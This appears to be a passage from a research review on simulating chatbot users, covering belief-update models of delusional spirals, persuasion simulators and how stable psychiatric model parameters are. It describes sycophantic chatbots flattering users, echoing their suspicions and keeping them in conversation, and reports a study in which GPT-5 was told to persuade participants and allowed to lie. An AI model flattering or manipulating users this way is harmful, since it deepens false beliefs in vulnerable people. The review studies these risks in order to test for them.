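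Morrin and colleagues, however, treat precision as something that can change within one user. They suggest that a user gives a chatbot's testimony more weight if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, writes warmly, adapts to the user or speaks in a natural voice. The same sentence might then have more influence after a month of daily chats than on the first day. They also expect beliefs to shift faster in people with high dopamine activity, little sleep or few social contacts, and more slowly in people who take antipsychotic drugs that block dopamine.

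A changing β would alter the predictions considerably. If a sceptical user's β is 0.5 for the first agreeing reply and rises by 0.1 with each further reply as she comes to trust the chatbot, she passes 99% certainty at the twelfth reply, the same point as the ideal user. With a constant β of 0.5, she would pass it at the 23rd. A tester who measured her β only at the start and assumed it stayed constant would expect her to be only about 92% sure after twelve replies.

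The paper offers hypotheses but no new data, and some of the causal links could run the other way. People may chat through the night because a delusion is already developing. But Morrin and colleagues propose randomised trials that could test their account, for example by varying how much a chatbot remembers or how often it challenges the user. Experiments with beads and cards cannot provide this information because they don't involve a warm or familiar source.

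### Do parameters matter if ideal reasoners spiral?

Chandra and colleagues' result could be taken to mean that clinical parameters are unnecessary. On this reading, if a perfect reasoner can become deluded, the fault lies with the chatbot, and developers should fix it without asking who is most at risk. Chandra and colleagues also advise against seeing delusional spirals as a symptom of irrational thinking.

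This is a sound argument for reducing sycophancy. The table lends it some support, since an always sycophantic chatbot eventually misleads half of the users with a β of 0.5, 1 or 2. But the simulation shows only that ideal reasoners can spiral, not how often real people do, or which people.

The naive ideal user becomes sure of a falsehood in about 31% of conversations at a π of 0.5, the lower end of the range that Chandra and colleagues cite for real chatbots. As a forecast for real users, that rate is far too high. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, which collects cases of AI-related delusions, had documented almost 300. Many cases surely go unrecorded, and most conversations don't concern a doubtful belief. Still, with a billion people using chatbots, a rate near 31% would be impossible to overlook.

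Parameters also matter more once conversations can end, because how fast users update then affects how many of them come to harm. If every user has a 5% chance of leaving after each reply from a chatbot that always supports the falsehood, about 77% of users with a β of 2 would stay long enough to pass 99% belief in it, compared with 57% of ideal users and 32% of those with a β of 0.5.

The user plays an even larger role in other models. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), the strength of the feedback loop is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. A pull back towards even odds, 2r, opposes it. When the product is larger than 2r, an even-handed view becomes unstable and belief settles on one side. With 2r at 1 and a chatbot that echoes at a strength of 1, a user with a flattery value of 0.8 would return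 to even odds, while the belief of a user with a value of 1.2 would settle at about 74%, which is too weak to call a delusion. The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has measured love of flattery on this scale.

The naive user is not an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, although Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users that way. She reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A user who underreacts to evidence happens to offset part of that mistake, but also learns more slowly from an honest chatbot.

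So differences between users probably matter, but these calculations can't show whether the parameters fitted in card and bead games are the right ones.

### Feelings, memory and leaving

In the loop, a reply affects belief only through the evidence it contains. "That must have hurt" contains no evidence about whether a colleague is plotting, so it would leave the user's belief unchanged. But Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that feeling understood may itself strengthen a belief, whatever the chatbot is validating. They also note that sycophancy can mean several behaviours, including agreeing, elaborating on a belief and mirroring emotions. The single number π covers only agreement. Leaving out elaboration is a serious omission, because a real user may start with a missed lunch invitation and end up believing in a whole conspiracy, whereas the loop's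 user considers the same claim throughout.

The model also has almost no memory. The naive user carries forward a single probability and never reconsiders what the chatbot said earlier. The chatbot responds only to her latest opinion, and its level of sycophancy, π, never changes. Paul Gallacher has extended the model so that the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that this makes spirals faster. The paper's own model adds other people, who pull each user's belief towards theirs. In its simulations, a few well-connected people who learn the truth can bring a whole network back from a false belief, but an isolated user has no such help.

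Finally, the simulated user never leaves before round 100. Real users can leave at any time, and Augustin and colleagues cite evidence from chat logs that conversations tend to continue when the chatbot endorses a delusion or tells users that they are important. Agreement may therefore harm users both by strengthening the belief and by keeping them there to hear more. If flattery cut the chance of leaving after each reply from 5% to 2.5%, the share of users with a β of 0.5 who stayed long enough to pass 99% would rise from 32% to 57%, even though they weighed evidence the same way.

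## How an equation is joined to a language model

A belief-updating rule takes in numbers and returns a number, but a chatbot reads and writes sentences. Suppose a man thinks there is a 40% chance that someone is watching him, and a chatbot tells him that he has always been perceptive and should trust his instincts. Before the rule can update his belief, the simulation has to convert this message into a number for how strongly it supports his suspicion. If the rule then returns 48%, the simulation has to generate what a man who is 48% sure would say next.

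In the designs built so far, a language model does both translations. The designs differ in what calculates the new belief: a separate program, the language model itself, or the language model within limits set by fixed rules. The choice matters for parameters from computational psychiatry because a fitted parameter is useful only if it changes the simulated user's beliefs as its equation specifies.

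### Beliefs outside the language model

Moore and colleagues store their simulated user's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of claims with arrows showing which claims make others more or less probable. One network in their system, PersuasionTrace, is built around the claim that social media are making people stupid. It also includes the claims that endless feeds shorten attention spans and that lessons in digital literacy prevent much of the damage. A message about attention spans can therefore raise the user's belief in the main claim without mentioning it.

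After each message from the chatbot, the simulated user goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five arguments. It scores which side each argument supports, which claims it bears on, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. An ordinary program turns these scores into likelihood ratios and updates the network.
3. The language model receives the new beliefs and writes a short reply to match, without stating any numbers.

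For an argument on the chatbot's side, the program uses this formula:

likelihood ratio = 1 + force × relevance × direction

Relevance runs from 0 to 1, and direction runs from 0 for a neutral argument to 1 for an argument wholly on the chatbot's side. The force is larger when the argument has a style that this user responds to. An argument with a force of 0.3, a relevance of 0.8 and a direction of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, which raises a claim from 50% to 54%. Three such arguments would raise it from 50% to 63%. Because no language model is involved in this step, a tester can see why a belief changed and can repeat the calculation with one number changed.

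The equation is explicit, but most of its inputs come from language models rather than people. One model proposed the claims and arrows for each of the 27 networks. Another estimated how the beliefs are related by filling in survey answers for "one randomly selected adult American". Moore and colleagues also assumed that some users respond only to logic, some only to emotion and some only to authority. They could not have measured this in their participants, because each had only one conversation.

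### Four turns with a persuader

The human data come from 255 conversations, most with exactly four turns. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each message from the chatbot, and at the end. The researchers instructed the chatbot, GPT-5, to persuade participants and allowed it to lie. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that they had been talking to a language model.

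Moore and colleagues sorted the belief trajectories of 84 participants who discussed the claim about social media into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The 40 in the other ended about 44 points closer, after a large early shift and a partial return. This suggests that an average user, who moves a moderate amount at every turn, would resemble hardly anyone. It doesn't show that there are two kinds of people, because the researchers set the sorting method to find two clusters.

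The partial return is also hard for the network to reproduce. GPT-5 argued for the same side throughout, so every argument that the language model scores correctly should push the user's belief in the same direction, and nothing in the network moves it back. A rule in which beliefs drift towards their starting point could produce a return if later messages had little effect.

A more serious gap for research on sycophancy is that the data show how people respond to a chatbot that contradicts them, not one that agrees. GPT-5 argued for the claim if a participant had rated it at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot that agreed with the participant would fill this gap, at least for harmless topics.

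### How the network user performed

Moore and colleagues compared the network user with two prompted personas. One replied to the persuader and reported its own belief after each message. The other did the same with the network's claims included in its instructions, but no program calculated its beliefs.

| Test | Network user | Prompted persona | Persona shown the claims | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
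| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting people's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Gap between arguing for and against a claim | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Extra movement under bare assertion | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | – |

The impressive scores in the first row came from a language model judge, GPT-5.4, which read each conversation together with the belief reports. They measure how well a simulated user fits GPT-5.4's idea of a person. That idea can't be entirely wrong, because the judge also rated real people highly. But language models that simulate people revise beliefs differently from the people they simulate, and a judge with the same flaw might not notice when a simulated user's beliefs change too quickly or too slowly.

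The second row compares simulated users with individual participants. The researchers gave each simulated user roughly the same starting beliefs as a real participant, ran the conversation, and measured how far its final beliefs were from that person's. The network user did best, but its lead was only about a fifth of a percentage point, and the test covered only the claim about social media. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

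The human figure in that row is the error from using other participants with similar starting beliefs as the prediction. All three simulated users had lower errors than this, but a prediction near the average can easily be more accurate than one taken from another person. Suppose three people end at 40%, 60% and 80%. A simulated user that always ended at 60% would be off by 13 points on average, whereas predicting each person from one of the other two would be off by 27. A low error therefore doesn't show that a simulated user varies as people do.

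The third row is better evidence for keeping beliefs outside the language model. A persona that is almost certain a claim is false should be about as hard to move as one that is almost certain it is true. But when the persona that saw the network's claims started with a 1% belief that felons should regain the right to vote, GPT-5 raised it to 93%. When the same persona started at 99%, GPT-5's arguments against the claim did not move it. The persona's answers probably reflected the language model's own opinion rather than the character's.

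In the last test, the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false, without giving reasons. Both prompted personas moved more under bare assertion than under GPT-5's arguments. One persona's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92% after bare assertions. The network user moved less under bare assertion than under argument, as one would hope.

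The simulated user's resistance to bare assertion is partly built in, however. The scoring instructions exclude "mere assertions of opinion without explanation" from logic, so an assertion that also lacks emotion and authority has little effect in the formula. Moore and colleagues did not test bare assertion on people, so nobody knows how much resistance would be realistic. This uncertainty matters a great deal for sycophancy, because "You're right, they are watching you" is also an assertion without a reason, and a simulated user that ignores such messages could make a sycophantic chatbot look harmless.

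The choice of simulated user also changed which chatbots looked most persuasive. Moore and colleagues ranked bare assertion alongside five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bare assertion came last with the network user, second with the ordinary persona, and first with the persona that saw the claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive with the network user than with the other simulated users. Persuasion tests in general may be part of the problem. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight methods on fifteen models, and no shared design feature, such as the number of turns or the presence of a simulated listener, reliably predicted which methods would agree.

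### A language model that follows the rule itself

A user who talks to a chatbot for hours may raise dozens of topics, and building a network for each one takes a lot of work. Cheng and colleagues avoid networks by having the language model apply the rule itself, an approach they call Equation-to-Behavior. In the simplest version, the instructions state an equation and its parameters, such as Grether's rule with a β of 2. The model then plays a court that hears the evidence from an Old Bailey trial in three batches and decides after each batch whether to convict.

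Large models changed their verdicts only roughly as each rule predicts. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence can't affect the final belief, because adding the same log-odds in a different order gives the same sum. Yet the models convicted more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. A simulated user with this bias might keep trusting a chatbot's early agreement after a later correction. A tester could then attribute this to the fitted parameters when it comes from the language model.

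Instructions for updating a belief also don't specify how certain a person must be before acting on it. One of the rules places the new belief halfway between the old one and the one given by Bayes' rule. Because the court started at 50%, this rule makes beliefs weaker but never moves them across 50%. A court that convicted whenever guilt was more likely than not would therefore convict as often as under Bayes' rule. After the first batch of evidence, with the strongest evidence first, GPT-OSS-120B came close to this, convicting in 97% of cases under the halfway rule and 93% under Bayes' rule. DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in only 7% of cases under the halfway rule, down from 55% under Bayes' rule, so it apparently required much more certainty. A tester would have to specify the decision threshold as well as the belief-updating rule.

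Small models often failed to follow the rules, so Cheng and colleagues trained three of them by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better answers. A program calculated the correct belief from the rule, and the reward depended on how close the model came:

reward = 1 − |reported belief − calculated belief|

If the rule gave 70% and the model reported 55%, the reward was 0.85. After training on a mixture of rules, the average belief error fell by 26.5% on parameter values outside the range used in training. The remaining error was 17 to 23 percentage points. That is large compared with the changes that matter in a conversation, where a single agreeing reply might raise a belief from 10% to 14%.

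The training also carried over poorly to some other rules. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on Grether's rule, the three models improved at Bayes' rule but got worse at motivated updating, in which a person trades accuracy against staying close to what they already believe. Llama-3.1-8B's error rose from 19 to 26 points. So a developer who wanted simulated users with a volatility belief would probably have to train the language model specifically on a volatility model.

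Cheng and colleagues chose the parameter values for most of their tests but fitted some to historical verdicts. For each of 446 Old Bailey sessions, covering 56,623 cases, they estimated α, β and a conviction threshold. They had seven language models decide the cases from ten of these sessions, using either the fitted numbers or a persona that described the same tendencies in words. The five stronger models matched the real verdicts more often with the numbers than with the persona, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, matched 80% with the numbers and 71% with the persona. The two Llama models did slightly better with the personas.

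This is encouraging because it suggests that exact numbers can add something to a description. But the researchers had fitted the parameters to the same verdicts that the models were then tested on, so the test doesn't show that the numbers would help predict new cases. Each set of parameters also summarises the decisions of many people rather than one individual, because a session contained about 127 cases on average and juries took part in deciding them.

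### A language model that works within limits

In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Cog-Sim, a simulated user used to help train chatbots that comfort people, ask for donations or haggle over prices. It has up to four beliefs, three desires and three intentions, each with a strength from 0 to 4, as well as a mood. A language model proposes how a message should change them, and fixed rules then limit the size of the change.

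The permitted size depends on two judgements. The first is whether the user thinks the argument through or responds to superficial cues, such as the speaker's confidence. Cog-Sim compares two scores:

thinking score = η × relevance × argument quality

cue score = (1 − η) × cue strength

Here η is the user's tendency to think things through, and the language model rates the other quantities as low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8). The second judgement is how far the message lies from the user's view. Users can accept a message close to their view, reject one far from it, and remain undecided about anything in between.

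Suppose a message is highly relevant and full of strong cues, but its argument is only of medium quality. A user with an η of 0.6 has a thinking score of 0.24 and a cue score of 0.32, so she goes by the cues. If she accepts the message, her beliefs can change by at most 0.3 points. For a user with an η of 0.7, the scores are 0.28 and 0.24, so she thinks the argument through and her beliefs can change by up to 1 point. This small increase in η more than triples the limit. If researchers ever fitted η to people, even a modest error could misclassify many of them as going by the cues or as thinking the argument through.

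Ma and colleagues tested whether stronger messages had stronger effects. In emotional support, for example, the messages ranged from weak evidence to relevant evidence and practical proposals. A language model rated how much the user had changed on a scale from 0 to 3. The average rating rose steadily with message strength in all three tasks, from 0.60 to 1.55 in emotional support. In other comparisons, a language model judged Cog-Sim more natural than prompted personas in every task, but Cog-Sim mostly had no clear advantage in consistency or in the size of its reactions when haggling.

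These tests show that Cog-Sim reacts in a sensible order, but not that the size of its reactions is right. People might change half as much, or twice as much, in response to the same messages. Ma and colleagues leave calibration on human data to future work.

In Cog-Sim, the language model first classifies each message as an attempt to influence the user, a request for information or a social remark, and only attempts to influence can change the user's beliefs. This rule would be a problem in tests for sycophancy. "That must have been frightening" would probably count as a social remark, so it could improve the user's mood but could not strengthen a suspicion. The loop between a Bayesian user and a sycophantic chatbot has the same limitation.

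*KnowSim* (2026) gives the language model less freedom. Its simulated users are learning about a topic, and the language model only labels how the chatbot handled each piece of information. Fixed rules then determine what the user knows. A clear explanation raises the user's knowledge by one step, unless the user lacks the necessary background or has too much to take in at once. A similar simulated user for beliefs could have the language model label each reply with a category such as agreement with a reason, agreement without one, or disagreement. A fitted equation could then calculate how much the user's belief changes.

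### Where a fitted parameter would go

None of these systems uses parameters from psychiatric studies, but each has a place for them. An evidence weight, β, would be simple to add to PersuasionTrace. The program would raise each likelihood ratio to the power of β, which is the same as multiplying its logarithm by β. With a β of 2, the argument with a ratio of 1.19 would have a ratio of 1.42 and raise a belief from 50% to 59% instead of 54%. With a β of 0.5, the same argument would raise the belief only to 52%.

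Adding a volatility belief requires more changes, because the program would have to store the volatility belief and the user's uncertainty as well as the belief itself. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) describes an extension of the hierarchical Gaussian filter to whole networks, which could in principle replace the update step in PersuasionTrace.

The filter also needs an outcome, such as whether a card won, which a chatbot's message does not provide. One solution would be to treat the message as an outcome, scored from 0 for full disagreement with the user's belief to 1 for full agreement. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a colleague is hostile, with a variance of 0.2, a κ of 1 and an ω2 of −2. The chatbot strongly suggests that the colleague is friendly, which the language model scores as 0.1. The user's suspicion would fall to 76% with a volatility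 belief of 0, and to 71% with one of 1.5.

With the same method, mild agreement from the chatbot would make this user less suspicious. If the language model scores a reply as 0.6, the prediction error is 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. With a likelihood ratio, the same reply would make her slightly more suspicious. Neither result is obviously wrong, since lukewarm support can disappoint someone who expected more. Laboratory studies don't help a tester choose between the two methods, because their outcomes are clear wins and losses. It might be safer to score only whether a reply agrees or disagrees.

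The tester also has to decide which things the simulated user treats as volatile. A colleague's loyalty or a chatbot's reliability can change from week to week, but the safety of a vaccine someone received last year can't. Someone who expects loyalties to shift constantly may have stable beliefs about medicine, so a volatility belief fitted to a card game might apply to some topics and not others.

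With Equation-to-Behavior, a developer could put the filter's equations in the instructions or use the filter to calculate which beliefs to reward. Either way, the model would have to track the uncertainty and the volatility belief over many turns, although neither appears in the conversation. The developer could show the model the current values at each turn, but a program would then be doing the calculation, and the design would be close to PersuasionTrace.

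In Cog-Sim, a parameter could widen or narrow the limits, for example by letting beliefs change more when the user expects more change. But a limit has an effect only when the language model proposes a larger change. If the model proposes a change of 0.4 points, the user's belief changes by 0.4 whether the limit is 0.5 or 1. Two users with very different fitted parameters could then behave identically, and fitting the equation to their behaviour would not recover the difference.

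Keeping the calculation outside the language model is therefore the most promising way to use clinical parameters, although building the networks takes work. A tester may not need a full network. To test whether a chatbot strengthens one particular suspicion, the tester could start with a single belief, as in the loop with a Bayesian user, and add related beliefs only if doing so improves predictions of how people respond. The language model would still have to score the chatbot's messages and write the user's replies, and it can make mistakes in either step.

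### Errors in scoring a message

Cheng and colleagues provide some of the little available data on how well a language model judges the strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the evidence in the Old Bailey trials, and 35 people then checked 435 items, using sliders to adjust the scores. The original and corrected scores agreed moderately, with correlations of about 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence. The checkers saw Gemini's scores first and left 206 of the items unchanged, so agreement would probably have been lower if people had scored the evidence from scratch.

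Some of the disagreement between language models and people is likely to be systematic. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared how the two respond to persuasive arguments. The strongest cues were the same for both, but new content and assertive language had more effect on people, while formatting and closeness to the topic had more effect on the models. A language model that scores a chatbot's replies might therefore give too much weight to a neat list of points and too little to a confident "trust me".

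Chen and colleagues found that every model became more resistant to persuasion when it judged an exchange as an outside observer instead of playing the person in it. PersuasionTrace scores arguments as an outside "expert persuasion analyst", so its scores may understate how persuasive the arguments would seem to the person receiving them.

A small bias in the language model's scores adds up over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot's agreement should have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the user who gives a 10% chance that his neighbours are hostile. If the language model scores each agreement as 1.5, his belief after ten agreeing replies will be 86% instead of 41%. Random errors have a smaller effect because they partly cancel out. If each score were off by the same amount but in a random direction, the typical error after ten replies would be about a third as large as the error from bias, measured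 in log-odds.

Repetition causes a related problem. A sycophantic chatbot may give the same reason five times in different words, and a scorer that treats each version as new evidence will move the belief five times. Some real people would respond the same way, but others would notice the repetition. PersuasionTrace's scoring instructions don't include a rule for discounting repeated arguments, so the effect of repetition depends on the language model doing the scoring, even though users could differ in how they respond to it.

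Biased scores also change what the fitted parameters mean. In the beads task, the experimenter knows how strong the evidence from each bead is, so β describes the participant. In a conversation, only the product of β and the scored evidence affects the belief. If the language model overstates every log-likelihood ratio by a factor of two, a user with a β of 0.5 will behave exactly like an ideal Bayesian. *Belief at Risk* (2026), which uses a language model to read evidence in a similar way, includes a value below one that reduces the effect of overconfident scores, much as a lower β would.

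A tester who fits β to people's conversations would therefore also be fitting the scorer's bias. That is acceptable for predictions as long as the scorer stays the same, but replacing it with a newer model could change every simulated user even if their parameters stayed the same. A β from the beads task doesn't include the scorer's bias, so the tester would first have to calibrate the scorer against people's own judgements of the messages.

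### Errors in wording a reply

Even if the program calculates a belief correctly and gives it to the language model as a number, the model may express a different belief. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) tested a similar problem with the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. The study compared language models' beliefs about how characters would play with the models' actions when role-playing those characters. The beliefs and actions often did not match, even when the researchers had supplied the beliefs.

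A simulated user's message can sound natural but express the wrong degree of confidence, and a reader who judges only how natural it sounds could easily miss the error. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) compared a model trained only on users' words with one also trained on their beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. The model trained only on words learned to write like a user but did not learn to track what the user believed.

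In a test for sycophancy, wording errors also change what the chatbot does next. In the loop with a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, a user who is 60% sure of the falsehood is at the tipping point. If the language model makes her sound 95% sure, the share of replies that support the falsehood rises from 50% to about 68%, and her belief will tend to grow. The program would update her belief correctly at every step, but in response to replies she would not have received if her messages had matched her belief.

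Wording affects real chatbots too, as the rewritten messages in SIM-VAIL showed, and confidence is only one of the features that might matter. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) lists four ways the expression of a belief can vary: grammatical form, the source given for the belief, how certain the speaker sounds, and tone. A belief of 48% determines at most how certain the speaker sounds. The language model determines the rest, and if it always phrases doubts as polite questions, for example, a chatbot could look safer than it would be with blunter users.

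Testers could check the wording by having readers estimate the user's belief from each reply and comparing their estimates with the calculated belief. If the calculated belief is 48% and readers estimate 80%, the language model should rewrite the reply before the chatbot receives it. A second language model could do most of this reading cheaply, but people would have to check a sample, because the two models might interpret a phrase the same way and a person quite differently.

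## Whether fitted parameters describe the person or the task

Even if a language model scored every message and worded every reply correctly, a simulated user's accuracy would still depend on the parameter values in its equation. A β fitted to a man's card choices helps simulate him only if the fitting method finds the right value, that value holds next month, and it applies when he is not playing cards.

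### Checking the method on artificial players

Nobody can observe a person's true learning rate directly, so researchers test their fitting methods on simulated players. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a test called parameter recovery, in which a researcher chooses parameter values, simulates players with those values, fits the model to the players' choices and compares the fitted values with the original ones. If the two correlate only weakly, either the code contains an error or the task provides too little information about the parameter. The original values should cover the same range as real people's, because a method that works for small values may fail for large ones.

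Recovery can fail because two parameters have similar effects. In simple learning models, the learning rate can be confused with the inverse temperature, which sets how consistently a player picks the option she expects more from. Suppose two players choose between a left and a right picture, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and both players start out expecting 0 from each picture. The first player has a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 10, and the second has a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 4.

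| Results of choosing left | First player expects | First player chooses left again | Second player expects | Second player chooses left again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.20 | 88% | 0.50 | 88% |
| Two wins | 0.36 | 97% | 0.75 | 95% |
| Two wins, then a loss | 0.29 | 95% | 0.38 | 82% |

The players behave almost identically until the loss, although the second expects about twice as much from the picture. To detect such a trade-off between parameters, Wilson and Collins recommend checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with each other when the values used to simulate the data did not. A trade-off does little harm if the aim is to predict card choices. It matters more for a simulated user, because she tells the chatbot how confident she is, and its reply depends on that.

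Model recovery applies the same check to whole equations. The researcher simulates data with each candidate model, fits all the models to each data set, and counts how often the model that produced the data fits best. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, one model fit best on 104 of the 120 data sets it had generated, and another on 101 of 120. Without this check, a researcher might conclude that patients learn by a different rule when the method is just biased towards that rule.

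The hierarchical Gaussian filter does better on model recovery than on parameter recovery. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) gave 39 healthy people Hauke and colleagues' advice task twice, two weeks apart. In simulations, they could distinguish the standard filter from the version with a drifting volatility belief. Parameter recovery was excellent for ω2 (0.96) but poor for κ (0.44) and the starting volatility belief, μ3(0) (about 0.5). Reed and colleagues had recovered μ3(0) even less well in their card game, and Sheffield and colleagues, who used the same game, recovered both μ3(0) and ω3 poorly.

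Trade-offs between parameters probably don't explain the poor recovery in the advice task, because fixing the values of the poorly recovered parameters one at a time did not improve recovery of the others. Karvelis and colleagues suggest that a choice between two options contains too little information and recommend graded responses. If they are right, belief reports from 0 to 100 after each message, like those Moore and colleagues collected, could yield better estimates of these parameters than card choices do.

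### The same person two weeks later

Researchers usually measure stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 means each person gets the same score every time. At 0.4, people who score two standard deviations above the mean in the first session will average only 0.8 standard deviations above it in the second.

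Karvelis, Paulus and Diaconescu (2023), in *Individual differences in computational psychiatry*, concluded that many computational measures were unreliable or of doubtful validity, and blamed the field's habit of testing people once on a single task. Several groups have tested people repeatedly:

- Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, retested 50 healthy people after two weeks.
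- Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, tested 90 people every week for twelve weeks.
- Kalender, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of computational parameters versus manifest behavior*, studied 179 adults, some of whom had psychotic disorders.
- Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, tested 548 members of the public and retested 115 of them after two weeks.

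| Study | Task | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Karvelis and colleagues | Advice from a changeable adviser | 0.04 to 0.56 |
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Four slot machines with changing odds | 0.45 to 0.63, and 0.01 for random lapses |
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | Gambles with stated odds | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Schurr and colleagues | Seven tasks | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| Kalender and colleagues | Two options with changing odds | 0.30 to 0.61 |
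| Pike and colleagues | Five tasks | 0.43 on average |

Attitudes to stated odds were more stable than most learning parameters, which is unfortunate for simulated users because belief updating is a form of learning. Kalender and colleagues also found that fitted parameters were no more stable than simple measures of behaviour. In *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, however, Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022) tested 40 healthy people twice on a reversal game and judged both behavioural and computational measures reliable enough. The only learning rate among Schurr and colleagues' parameters reached a reliability of 0.90, but their method drew on all twelve sessions. When they treated the sessions as unrelated, most of their parameters had poor reliability.

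Low stability can mean that the method measures a stable trait badly, or that the person really has changed. Karvelis and colleagues separated the two by comparing stability with recovery, which shows how well the method would do if people played the same way each time. For ω2, recovery was 0.96 but stability was below 0.5, so most of the instability probably came from changes in how people played. For κ, poor measurement contributed much more. Its stability was 0.04, but rose to 0.40 without four of the participants.

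Practice explained little of the instability. Karvelis and colleagues suspect passing states such as mood, motivation and energy, but did not measure them. Part of the apparent change could also come from the model itself, because recovery tests assume that people follow the equation exactly.

Schurr and colleagues asked about mood and linked it to only three of their 19 parameters, all of which concern how random a person's choices are. Practice affected nearly all the parameters, but much of the week-to-week variation remained unexplained. Their simulations of people with fixed parameters produced almost perfect stability, which suggests that the real participants had changed.

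If a simulated user talks to a chatbot for months, its parameters should therefore probably change over time. A person's state at a given moment may matter more than their traits. Karvelis and colleagues cite a study in which sleep deprivation, but not proneness to psychosis, affected how stably people perceived moving dots.

Mkrtchian and colleagues also tested whether parameters from the first session predicted choices in the second. In the slot machine game, the model fitted to a person's first session assigned their later choices an average probability of 42%, compared with 25% for guessing. A person's own parameters predicted their choices significantly better than other participants' parameters, but not significantly better than the group's average parameters. In the gambles with stated odds, people's own parameters predicted better than both. A simulated user built from one person's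 learning parameters might therefore predict that person no better than one built from the group's averages, even in the same game.

### The same person in another game

For *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, play three learning games in one session. The average learning rate after a good outcome was 0.22 in a game with unreliable rewards, 0.77 in a game where the correct box kept switching sides, and 0.07 in a game with reliable rewards, where working memory accounted for part of the learning in the model. If a simulated user were 50% sure of something and received one confirming outcome, these rates would raise her confidence to 61%, 89% and 54%.

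Eckstein and colleagues found no evidence that people with the highest learning rates in one game also had the highest in the others. Such consistency would have let a tester convert one game's scale into another's, and the different averages would not have mattered much. The randomness of people's choices carried over to some extent, though less than the method's precision would have allowed.

Pike and colleagues obtained a similar result with five tasks. Only two of the tasks had learning rates, and people's learning rates in one were unrelated to those in the other, although one of the two tasks gave mostly unstable parameters. The strongest correlation between similar parameters from different tasks was 0.35, for choice consistency. Grouping parameters by task fitted the data better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, although neither grouping fitted well. Parameters'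 correlations with symptoms of depression and anxiety were around 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation.

Sheffield and colleagues' study of patients and controls is more relevant to psychosis. Its 87 participants played the reversal game with three decks and rated explanations in short stories. Most also played an explore-exploit game, in which they chose between staying with a slot machine that paid well and trying one they knew less about. No correlation between tasks remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, people who learned faster about volatility in the reversal game also tended to learn faster at the start of the slot machine game (a correlation of 0.28) and to handle the evidence in the stories better. Sheffield and colleagues see this as a promising sign of convergence. However, people who expected more volatility tended to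 learn more slowly at the start of the slot machine game, the opposite of what a general belief about volatility should produce.

Unreliable measurement may hide some of the agreement. If two parameters each have a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 between them will appear as 0.2, and a study of 87 people could easily miss that. So people may still have a general tendency to update quickly or slowly, but these results give a tester no basis for inferring it from a single game.

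### What an average patient leaves out

A tester could build one "psychosis user" from the average of a patient group instead of simulating individuals. Suppose β follows a bell curve in both patients and healthy people, with averages of 1.2 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. With 100 people per group, the difference would be statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the two distributions would overlap by about 80%, and 31% of patients would have a lower β than the average healthy person. If the simulated user had a β of 1.2, 20% of patients would have a β within 0.1 of it, and so would 17% of healthy people.

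Real differences can be just as modest. In Sheffield and colleagues' study, the rate of leaving a winning deck was the only main measure that differed significantly between patients and controls (p = 0.04). Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen patient would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen control about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The true gap could be larger than the measured one. Low reliability shrinks differences between groups as well as correlations between individuals (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025). If the groups really differed by 0.8 standard deviations, a measure with a reliability of 0.4 would show a difference of only 0.5. Small samples cause the opposite error in published results. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so if the expected measured difference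 is 0.5, every significant result will exaggerate it. Many of the studies in Katthagen and colleagues' review had fewer than 30 patients.
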